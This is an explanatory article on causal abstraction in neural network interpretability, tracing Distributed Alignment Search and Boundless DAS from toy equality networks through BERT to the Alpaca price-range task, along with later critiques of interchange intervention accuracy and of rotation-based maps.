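# Causal Abstraction and Distributed Alignment Search in 2023 Interpretability Research

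## What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description of how a system works is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained machine learning models, use it to define precisely what it means for a neural network to compute its answers by a particular human-readable algorithm. In 2023 Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, built two methods on the theory, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) in March and Boundless DAS in May. They applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model.

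A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, multiplies them by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Each position in the list is a neuron. Language models such as Alpaca are transformers, which keep a separate list of activations, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each layer adds to this list twice. First, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network of the kind described above, processes each token's list separately. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but no labels show what each one represents.

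### Why correct answers are not enough

Perfect accuracy on a task doesn't show which algorithm a network implements, because different algorithms can solve the same task. Suppose the task is to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z) for four objects w, x, y and z. The answer is True when both pairs match or when neither does, so (A,A,B,B) and (A,B,C,D) are True while (A,B,C,C) is False. The obvious algorithm computes the left and right equalities, then compares the results. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives. One has only the left equality as an intermediate step. The other stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly.

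The same goes for explanation methods that fit a simple model to a network's outputs, because two networks with identical behaviour get the same explanation, whatever happens inside them. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) make this criticism of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of this kind, in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*.

Examining a network's activations gives only limited evidence of which algorithm it implements. A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable, such as whether w = x, from the activations of a layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but later layers may never use it. A powerful probe may also compute the variable itself. For example, it can learn to compare w and x from a layer that only holds copies of them. In 2020 experiments that Geiger and colleagues cite, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that probing success did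 not correlate with whether a concept had a causal effect in a language model.

### Swapping values between two runs

To find out what a network uses, one has to change something in it and observe the result. Causal models formalize this process. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from others. The equality algorithm is a causal model with four input variables, two intermediate variables and an output. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and rules defined by the weights. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally computes it, and recomputes everything downstream.

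The main intervention in the Stanford work is the interchange intervention, which other researchers call activation patching or resampling ablation. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records some internal value, then runs it on a base input, replacing the same internal value with the recorded one.

Let the base input be (A,A,B,B) and the source input be (A,B,C,C). In the algorithm, the left equality is True for the base and False for the source. Copying the source's value into the base run makes the left equality False while the right equality stays True, so the output changes from True to False. If a group of neurons encodes the left equality, copying their activations from the source run must flip the network's answer too. If the neurons encoded only the identity of the first object, the copy would change nothing, because that object is A in both inputs.

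A better source is (A,B,C,D). The correct answer is True for both this source and the base, but the algorithm predicts False after the swap. A network that also outputs False cannot have copied the source's answer.

### Alignment, abstraction and a score

An alignment determines which neurons to swap. It maps each variable of the high-level model (the short algorithm proposed as an explanation) to a set of neurons, and it includes a function that translates the activations of that set into a value of the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a network that they wired by hand for the equality task. Its first hidden layer has eight neurons. They align the four that receive input only from the first pair of objects with the left equality, and the other four with the right equality. The alignment leaves out the next hidden layer. They also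 prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: leaving out some low-level variables, merging others into groups, and merging the many values of a group into the few values of a high-level variable.

The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network L when, for every input x and every intervention that the alignment can translate,

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

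Here I ← i means setting the neurons I to the values i, and τ is the translation from network to algorithm. The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state. The right side translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values for the intermediate variables as well as the output.

Nobody knows in advance how to translate an arbitrary pattern of activations into True or False. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations that actual inputs produce. The activations of a group of neurons on an input are taken to represent the value of the algorithm's variable on that same input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, there is no consistent translation, and therefore no abstraction.

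Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and for networks trained on complicated tasks it will rarely hold. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. With one source per intervention,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Inputs}|^{2}} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\{\tau(N_{b,s}) = A_{b,s}\}$$

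where N is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, A is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and the bold 1 counts a pair as one if the two agree and as zero otherwise. With k sources the sum runs over all combinations of k + 1 inputs.

A toy network from Geiger and colleagues illustrates the measure. It computes "p and q", with True coded as 1 and False as 0. One hidden neuron holds 0.94p − 0.34q, the other holds 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs True if their sum exceeds 1.8. The sums for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network is always right. One possible test aligns p with the first neuron and uses a base with p False and q True, and a source with both True. Copying p from the source makes the algorithm output True. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps 0.94 from the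 base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs False.

That one mismatch rules out exact abstraction under this alignment, even though the network never makes a mistake on the task. The other fifteen pairs of base and source match, so the IIA is about 94 per cent. A network that always output False would score 75 per cent, because the algorithm predicts False for twelve of the sixteen pairs. An IIA figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial network would score.

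### What a perfect score shows

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Alpaca, concludes from the formal theory that an IIA of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure in the network, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". However, IIA compares only outputs, while the definition of abstraction also covers the intermediate variables.

Because of this gap, an explanation can keep a perfect score even if it includes a step the network doesn't compute. Suppose someone adds a step to the equality algorithm that computes whether w = z but never uses the result, and aligns it with neurons that have no influence on the network's output. Swapping values there changes neither the algorithm's output nor the network's, so the score remains perfect. The full definition would rule out the explanation if two inputs gave those neurons the same activations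 but differed on whether w = z. A step that affects the answer is harder to fake, since swapping its value usually changes the output.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether over thirty metrics could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They used ten systems whose correct high-level explanation is known, including a simulated gas, a predator–prey model, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor and a transformer compiled from a short program, and wrote deliberately wrong explanations for each. Metrics based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or information content did not reliably separate the good explanations from the bad. Only causal metrics did, and only when they also disturbed the unmapped variables, the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out as irrelevant.

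Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) applied to a wide range of the systems but did poorly on six small cases that the team built, each to isolate one flaw. The table compares IIA with a version of the team's metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, that leaves unmapped variables alone.

| Flaw in the explanation | IIA detects it | Causal Abstraction Error without unmapped variables detects it |
|---|---|---|
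| An unmapped variable scales the output | No | No |
| An unmapped backup path can switch the output on | No | No |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong formula, and a later step compensates | No | Yes |
| An intermediate variable supposedly drives the output but does not | Yes | Yes |
| The rule is wrong only for an internal state that no input produces | Yes | Yes |
| The output supposedly bypasses an intermediate variable that in fact drives it | No | Yes |

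The full Causal Abstraction Error, which does disturb unmapped variables, caught all six. For most systems about 30 sampled interventions were enough.

Some "No" entries in the IIA column are weaker evidence against IIA than others. In the case with the wrong formula, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then two thirds of m, plus 3. Both output 2x + 3, and their outputs still match when m is replaced with its value from another run. The explanation is wrong if the scale of m has a fixed meaning, as it does in this benchmark, but activations in a neural network have no such units. IIA uses the runs themselves to match the network's values to the algorithm's, so 2x in the network may stand for 3x in the algorithm.

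The miss in the bypass case is more puzzling. By the definition of IIA, swapping the intermediate variable should change the system's output but not the explanation's, producing a mismatch. The miss may come from how the benchmark chooses its swaps. The detection of a flaw in a state that no input produces is also odd, because interchange interventions copy only values that occur in some run. The noise that the team adds to every variable might explain this detection.

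The two misses that involve unmapped variables matter most for work on neural networks, where researchers typically explain a small part of the network and claim that the rest is irrelevant. Swapping the mapped parts does not test that claim. Evidence that disturbing the unmapped variables helps is still limited. Most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables, so the evidence comes largely from the purpose-built cases, and the one neural network in the collection got its weights from a compiler rather than from training.

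### The programme before March 2023

The theory began outside neural network research. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined an "exact transformation" between causal models, a condition under which two models at different levels of detail describe the same system consistently. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined constructive abstraction, which also requires each high-level variable to correspond to its own cluster of low-level variables. Other researchers applied similar ideas to weather patterns and brains. Geiger and colleagues argue that neural networks suit the theory better than either, because an experimenter can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision.

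In 2020, Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used interchange interventions on a version of Google's language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that the model internally represents entailment between words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Potts, connected such experiments to the formal theory. For each intermediate variable of an algorithm for the sentence task, the team searched the network for a matching representation. They counted a pair of examples as a success when swapping the variable's value in the algorithm gave the same result as swapping the representation in the network.

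*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reversed the earlier approach by introducing interchange intervention training. This method starts with an algorithm and trains the network until its responses to swaps match the algorithm's.

The January 2023 paper by Geiger, Potts and Icard extended the theory of interchange interventions, which had covered only explanations with a single intermediate variable, to explanations with several. It also showed that IIA is a measure of approximate abstraction. An expanded version with eleven authors appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025 under a new title, *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Among other additions, it broadened the notion of intervention so that the theory could handle high-level variables that share neurons.

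In early 2023 the practical methods could not yet do that, which Geiger and colleagues name as one of two obstacles. The other was that researchers had to search for an alignment by brute force. If each neuron in a layer may belong to the left equality, the right equality or neither, a layer of 16 neurons allows about 43 million assignments. For the 768 neurons that BERT devotes to each token, the number has 367 digits. Researchers could try only some candidates, and when none scored well, they could not tell whether the network did not implement the algorithm or the search had missed the right alignment.

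Even an exhaustive search would have failed in some cases, because it covered only alignments in which each variable has its own neurons. Connectionist researchers had argued since the 1980s that a single neuron can help represent several things at once. In the toy network for "p and q", both hidden neurons mix the two inputs, so p and q can't be assigned to separate neurons. But rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate numbers and removes the mismatch.

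## Distributed Alignment Search and its first experiments

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) is easiest to follow on the toy network that computes "p and q". That network failed the test when the first neuron's value from the run on (True, True) replaced its value in the run on (False, True). Geiger and colleagues chose the network's weights so that the hidden layer rotates the input pair (p, q) by 20 degrees.

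Suppose the experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before copying. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), which are the original inputs. Copying the first coordinate turns the base into (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum of 1.88 is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network now outputs True, as the algorithm predicts. The network already represented p, but across both neurons rather than in a single one.

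Copying the neuron produces activations of 0.60 and 0.94, which no input to this network produces together. The rotated swap produces exactly the activations for (True, True). Every rotated swap in this network matches the activations of some real input, and IIA rises from 94 to 100 per cent.

### The rotated swap and how DAS learns it

Geiger and colleagues call the rotated swap a distributed interchange intervention. It replaces a layer's activations on the base input with

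$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R\,h_{s_j})\Big)$$

Here h_b is the layer's activations on the base, h_{s_j} is its activations on source j, and R is the rotation. Each of Y_1 to Y_k is a group of rotated dimensions that stands for one high-level variable, and Y_0 contains the remaining dimensions. Proj keeps the part of a vector that lies in a group and sets the rest to zero. The intervention rotates all the activations, overwrites the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the sources, and rotates the result back. The network then finishes its computation. If R is the identity, the intervention is an ordinary swap of neurons.

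For a variable with a single dimension, along a direction r of length one, the formula reduces to

$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(r\cdot h_s - r\cdot h_b\big)\,r$$

The swap measures how far the source and the base differ along r, then moves the base that far along r. A rotation therefore reads and writes a variable along the same direction.

Training changes neither the network nor the algorithm. DAS adjusts only R, by gradient descent, to minimize

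$$-\sum_{b,\,s}\log P_R\big(A_{b,s}\big)$$

where A is the algorithm's output after a swap from source s into base b, and P_R is the probability that the network gives to this output after the rotated swap. This is the cross-entropy loss common in training classifiers, except that the correct labels come from the algorithm's counterfactual runs. The software keeps R orthogonal throughout, meaning that R preserves all lengths and angles. When the algorithm has two intermediate variables, some training examples swap one of them and others swap both, each from its own source.

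The experimenter still has to propose the algorithm, generate inputs that vary its variables, and choose the layer, token and number of dimensions for each variable. Making these choices still takes work in 2026. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a manual search over the number of dimensions as part of standard DAS, and *PLOT* (2026) presents a method for narrowing down the location, because DAS may otherwise have to fit alignments at many sites.

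Within one layer, though, DAS is much faster than an exhaustive brute-force search. DAS took 502 seconds on the equality task. Brute-force search checked 32 candidate alignments in 31 seconds, but checking all 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 19 years. The number of parameters in DAS's rotation grows with the square of the number of activations it rotates. Rotating BERT's activations for all tokens together would have required 15.4 billion parameters, so the team rotated only one token's activations.

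### The equality network

For the task (w = x) = (y = z), the team trained small three-layer networks on 1.92 million examples, with random vectors as objects. The networks answered perfectly, even for vectors they had never seen. The team then used DAS to test the three algorithms described earlier.

The table gives IIA for the network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, alongside the two neuron-aligned baselines. The test cases are balanced between True and False, so a network that always gave the same answer would score about 0.50.

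| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equalities, nearest match to the learned rotation that uses whole neurons | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Even two dimensions per variable gave a score of 0.97 in layer 1. The brute-force baseline was weak because it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons. The nearest neuron-aligned match scored 0.73, which is far below 1.00 but 13 points above the baseline, so the brute-force search missed better neuron-aligned alignments.

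These scores are the best of three random starts, measured on the data used to train the rotation. Using training data matters little in this experiment, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and the team fitted it to 640,000 examples.

A perfect score doesn't show what the left-equality dimensions contain. They might hold the two objects w and x themselves, since copying both objects also copies whether they are equal. To check, Geiger and colleagues froze the learned rotation and trained another one inside the left-equality subspace to look for the first object's identity. IIA stayed at about 0.51, and they conclude that the network encodes the abstract relation and no longer represents the objects. However, the subspace test adds little, because DAS never scored above 0.55 for the first object's identity even when it could search a whole layer.

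### BERT and word entailment

The other experiment used a BERT model trained on MoNLI, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second. The algorithm reverses the word relation if there is a negation and otherwise returns it unchanged.

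DAS searched the 768 activations of a special token that BERT uses for classification. IIA reached 1.00 in layer 9 with 256 dimensions for each variable, compared with 0.67 in layer 7 and 0.86 in layer 11. The nearest neuron-aligned match scored 0.51. The paper's brute-force figures for this task can't be trusted because all nine are identical to those for the equality task, probably through a copying error.

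This time the subspace test succeeded. Within the dimensions for word entailment, DAS found a representation of word identity with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the apparent entailment variable is a "data structure" holding two words. BERT may not have compared the words at that point. The abstraction can still hold, because the formal definition allows the comparison to happen in the translation from activations to values. So a perfect IIA for a variable does not show that the network has already computed it.

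The scores again come from training data and the best of three starts. This is a more serious weakness here because a rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters, and the team had 24,000 training examples for the two-variable algorithm. An appendix plots accuracy on unseen examples, but the headline figures do not include it.

The team also ran DAS on equality networks with random, untrained weights, which perform at chance, to test whether it could produce high scores without any learned structure. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take this as a check that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results support this for small layers, but very wide layers of random weights evidently contain enough accidental structure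 for a search to exploit. A high score in a very wide layer should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained network.

### Why the map should be a rotation

Geiger and colleagues point out that the theory allows any invertible, differentiable map, not just a rotation, and that a rotation will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. They used rotations because non-linear maps are harder to compute and seemed unnecessary given the linear connections inside networks. This choice assumes that networks store information in linear subspaces, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis.

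The restriction turns out to carry much of the method's weight. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted invertible maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- The activations of every layer identify the input uniquely.
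- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof is constructive. Because the activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that finds the value of the algorithm's variable and stores it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map selects activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the result into an answer.

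The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also include untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with rotations and with reversible neural networks as maps, and scored both on unseen test data. Rotations reproduced the original pattern, with IIA falling sharply by layer 3. With the non-linear maps, both algorithms that use equalities scored almost perfectly in every layer. Whether the network appears to have merged the two equalities by layer 3 therefore depends on the choice of map. On an untrained network, the most complex map scored above 80 per cent.

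Sutter and colleagues found starker results in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models, open models with snapshots from throughout training, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. These maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

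Scores on the training snapshots depended heavily on the map. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the first step to the last, so its score did not indicate when the model learned the task. One- and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only as training went on. Rotations scored close to perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

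Sutter and colleagues note that this last pattern favours rotations, but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Rotations, too, sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers studying probes had run into the same problem and never settled how much complexity to allow.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) replied in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem, and even that a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map can match to it. On their view, such a map gives an experimenter control over the network in the algorithm's terms, which is all that a minimal notion of implementation should require. But not every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation predicts what the network will do on new inputs, after further training, or on variants of the task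 not specified in advance. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the network itself maps new inputs onto the algorithm's variables.

They argue for linear maps on the grounds that a variable that later layers can easily read is more likely to play the same role on new inputs. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. They do not claim that linear maps always suffice. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for instance, store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. But they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in pretrained large language models.

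Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate their case when they reply that multi-layered reversible networks could not even learn the required maps. This is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, where IIA stayed near 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the hidden states seem to encode that identity. For the other algorithms, reversible networks learned the maps with near-perfect scores.

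Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the emphasis on generalization. When the training and test sentences for the Pythia models used different names, the non-linear map failed on the test set. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. It had done well on unseen sentences that used names from the training set, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

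### Spurious variables under linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps have a version of the same problem. Suppose a language model chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and we add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. We then swap activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If the base has a masculine subject and the source a feminine one, and they otherwise match, the swap moves the activations by one unit along the verb direction. If that is far enough, the output changes from "is" to "are", and gender appears to control the number of the verb.

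They call such a variable a parasite feature. It links one direction, which separates the inputs, to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can always make this link if the inputs separate cleanly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. The difference follows from the one-dimensional formula. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so if the two directions are at right angles, it can pass on at most half of the difference between the inputs. A general linear map can read along one direction, write along another and amplify the effect by any amount.

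The experiments used a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on two of the dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this combined map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Plain rotations also had some effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

Two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B was a more troubling case because the proposed variable, which records whether to carry the one, is plausible. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map finds it. However, the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy, and no sensible algorithm does that. Removing the two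 dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but together the two results make it unlikely that the model adds with the variable the map found.

Testing on new words does not reliably expose parasite features either. In another experiment, the team trained a map to make a review's topic (entertainment or food) control whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data, the swap still made the target judgement 37 times more probable relative to the alternative, on average. Generalization is therefore a weaker safeguard, at least when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones.

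Sutter and colleagues found more telling evidence when they moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the gender variable, masculine and feminine sentences formed separate clusters, but both lay in the region where the verb stays singular, and only the swap moved sentences out of it.

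## Boundless DAS and the search for an algorithm in Alpaca

DAS does not learn how many dimensions a variable occupies, so the experimenter has to repeat the training for each size they want to test. Alpaca has 4,096 dimensions per token in each layer, and one training run took Wu and colleagues about an hour and a half on a single A100 processor. At that rate, testing every size for one token in one layer would take more than eight months, while testing only a few could miss the right one.

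### Learning the size of a subspace

Boundless DAS learns the size together with the rotation. It keeps the rotated dimensions in a fixed order and gives each variable the stretch between two boundaries. Gradient descent can't adjust a sharp boundary, because a tiny shift usually leaves the same dimensions inside and changes nothing. The method therefore starts with blurred boundaries. For variable j, each rotated dimension k gets a weight between 0 and 1:

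$$(M_j)_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\right)$$

Here b_j and b_{j+1} are the learned boundaries, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The temperature β sets how blurred the boundaries are.

Suppose the boundaries are 2 and 5. At temperature 2, dimension 3 gets a weight of σ(0.5) × σ(1) ≈ 0.62 × 0.73 ≈ 0.46. The table compares this weight with that of dimension 7, which lies outside the boundaries.

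| Temperature | Weight of dimension 3 | Weight of dimension 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The weights determine how much of each dimension comes from the source:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\sum_{j} M_j\big)\circ R\,h_b + \sum_{j} M_j\circ R\,h_{s_j}\Big)$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. With a weight of 0.46, the new value of dimension 3 is 46 per cent source and 54 per cent base. Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training and rounded the weights to 0 or 1 for the evaluation, so the final test is an ordinary DAS swap with a learned number of dimensions. For simplicity, they gave all variables of an algorithm the same number of dimensions.

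To see how large the learned subspaces are, they sampled 100 runs. In some, the subspace shrank to nothing, which they interpret as a failure to find a causal role. In the others, each variable ended up with 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, and IIA stayed stable while the subspace shrank. These may not be the smallest subspaces that would work, because the loss function given in the paper does not penalize size.

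### The price-tagging task

Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions. The team needed a task that required an intermediate step and that Alpaca could mostly solve. In early 2023, they tried mathematics, logic, coding and other problems on several open models, but found few that the models did well.

The experiments use a task in which Alpaca judges whether a price lies in a given range. For example, a prompt might say "Please say yes only if it costs between 2.00 and 6.50 dollars, otherwise no", followed by the amount 5.00 dollars, for which the right answer is "Yes". All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99, and the bounds are 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ranges. On this restricted task, it answered 85 per cent of the prompts correctly.

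The team proposed four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer:

- **Left boundary:** one true-or-false variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound. The output step checks the upper bound.
- **Left and right boundary:** two true-or-false variables record whether the amount is above the lower bound and below the upper bound. The answer is "Yes" if both are true.
- **Mid-point distance:** a variable holds the mid-point of the range. The answer is "Yes" if the amount is no further from the mid-point than half the width of the range.
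- **Bracket identity:** one variable holds both bounds, and the output step compares the amount with them.

A swap can distinguish the left-boundary variable from simpler quantities. Suppose the base input has an amount of 1.00 dollar and a range of 2.00 to 6.50, and the source input has an amount of 9.00 dollars and a range of 3.00 to 8.00. The correct answer to both is "No", since the first amount is too low and the second too high. Copying the left-boundary variable from the source makes the base amount count as above its lower bound. The base amount is also below its upper bound, so the algorithm predicts "Yes". If the swapped subspace held the source's final answer, the network would still output "No". It would also output "No" if the subspace held only the source's amount, because 9.00 dollars is outside the base's range.

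Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They also tested the token before the amount as a control. Each rotation had about 8.4 million free parameters and was trained on 20,000 examples, so it could easily overfit. But the scores come from separate test sets of 1,000 examples each, unlike the headline figures for the equality and entailment tasks.

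### Scores and their baselines

The table gives each algorithm's highest IIA across all layers and tokens. The baseline is the approximate IIA with a random rotation. The last column shows the gain over the baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85.

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Baseline | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
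| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

A score of 0.72 looks much closer to 0.86 than it is if the baselines are left out. The baselines differ because the algorithms differ in how often a swap should change the answer. If an algorithm predicts no change in 60 per cent of cases, a swap that does nothing will score about 0.60. Scores above 0.85 are possible because a swap sometimes puts the network in a state where it answers better.

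The scores are the best across three random starts and all locations, which inflates them somewhat. But with 1,000 test examples, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain the gap between the boundary algorithms and the other two.

The evidence against bracket identity is weaker than its low score suggests. Alpaca reads the range before the amount, so it must store the bounds somewhere in the earlier part of the prompt, which the search did not cover. The score shows only that the method found no single token from the amount onwards that carried the whole range.

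The boundary variables appear most clearly around layer 10, a token or two after the amount. Scores drop over the next four tokens and rise again at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks at the earlier location, then copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

### Robustness tests and controls

The team then tested whether the alignments still worked when the prompts changed. The test with a new price range used the left-boundary algorithm, and the other tests used the algorithm with both boundaries.

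| Test | Task accuracy | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| New price range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 |

For the new price range, the researchers trained the rotation on prompts with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on prompts with a range of $2.51 to $5.51. A subspace tied to the $5.49 threshold should have failed on the second range. GPT-4 wrote the irrelevant sentences, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." Adding them shifted the position of every later token. In the "True" and "False" test, scores fell mainly in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca is presumably choosing the answer word.

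The IIA of 0.71 for wrong answers is less impressive than it looks. Wu and colleagues compare it with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right output. A fairer baseline is the score for swaps that do nothing. There are only two possible answers, so when the algorithm predicts that a swap will change the correct answer, it predicts the wrong answer Alpaca already gave. If that is true of half the swaps, the baseline is about 0.50.

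Two controls tested whether the method could have produced the scores by itself. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one reduced IIA for the two-boundary algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10. The other control ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. The method had found directions that pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. It could also push the model towards "dog" and "give". The score fell to 0 per cent on all the robustness tests and on a second random model.

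Wu and colleagues say that the robustness checks "definitively clarify the situation". The checks do show that Alpaca's alignments are not accidents of the kind found in the random model. But parasite features can survive a change of vocabulary, so passing such tests doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses the variable.

*Perturbation* (2026) objects more broadly that researchers train DAS on the same measure they use to judge it, so it may recover their hypothesis rather than the model's own representation. The paper cites CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, who added control tasks because of the results on random models. After they corrected for each method's flexibility, DAS was on average less selective than methods that do not train for a causal effect, including one that just takes the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.

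### How much of Alpaca's behaviour the algorithm explains

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca achieves "near-perfect task performance" because it implements a simple algorithm. Alpaca's accuracy was 85 per cent, which is not near-perfect, although it rose to about 95 per cent on prompts with a fixed range. The algorithm never makes mistakes, so it cannot explain Alpaca's errors. The team acknowledges this and calls for future work to model those errors.

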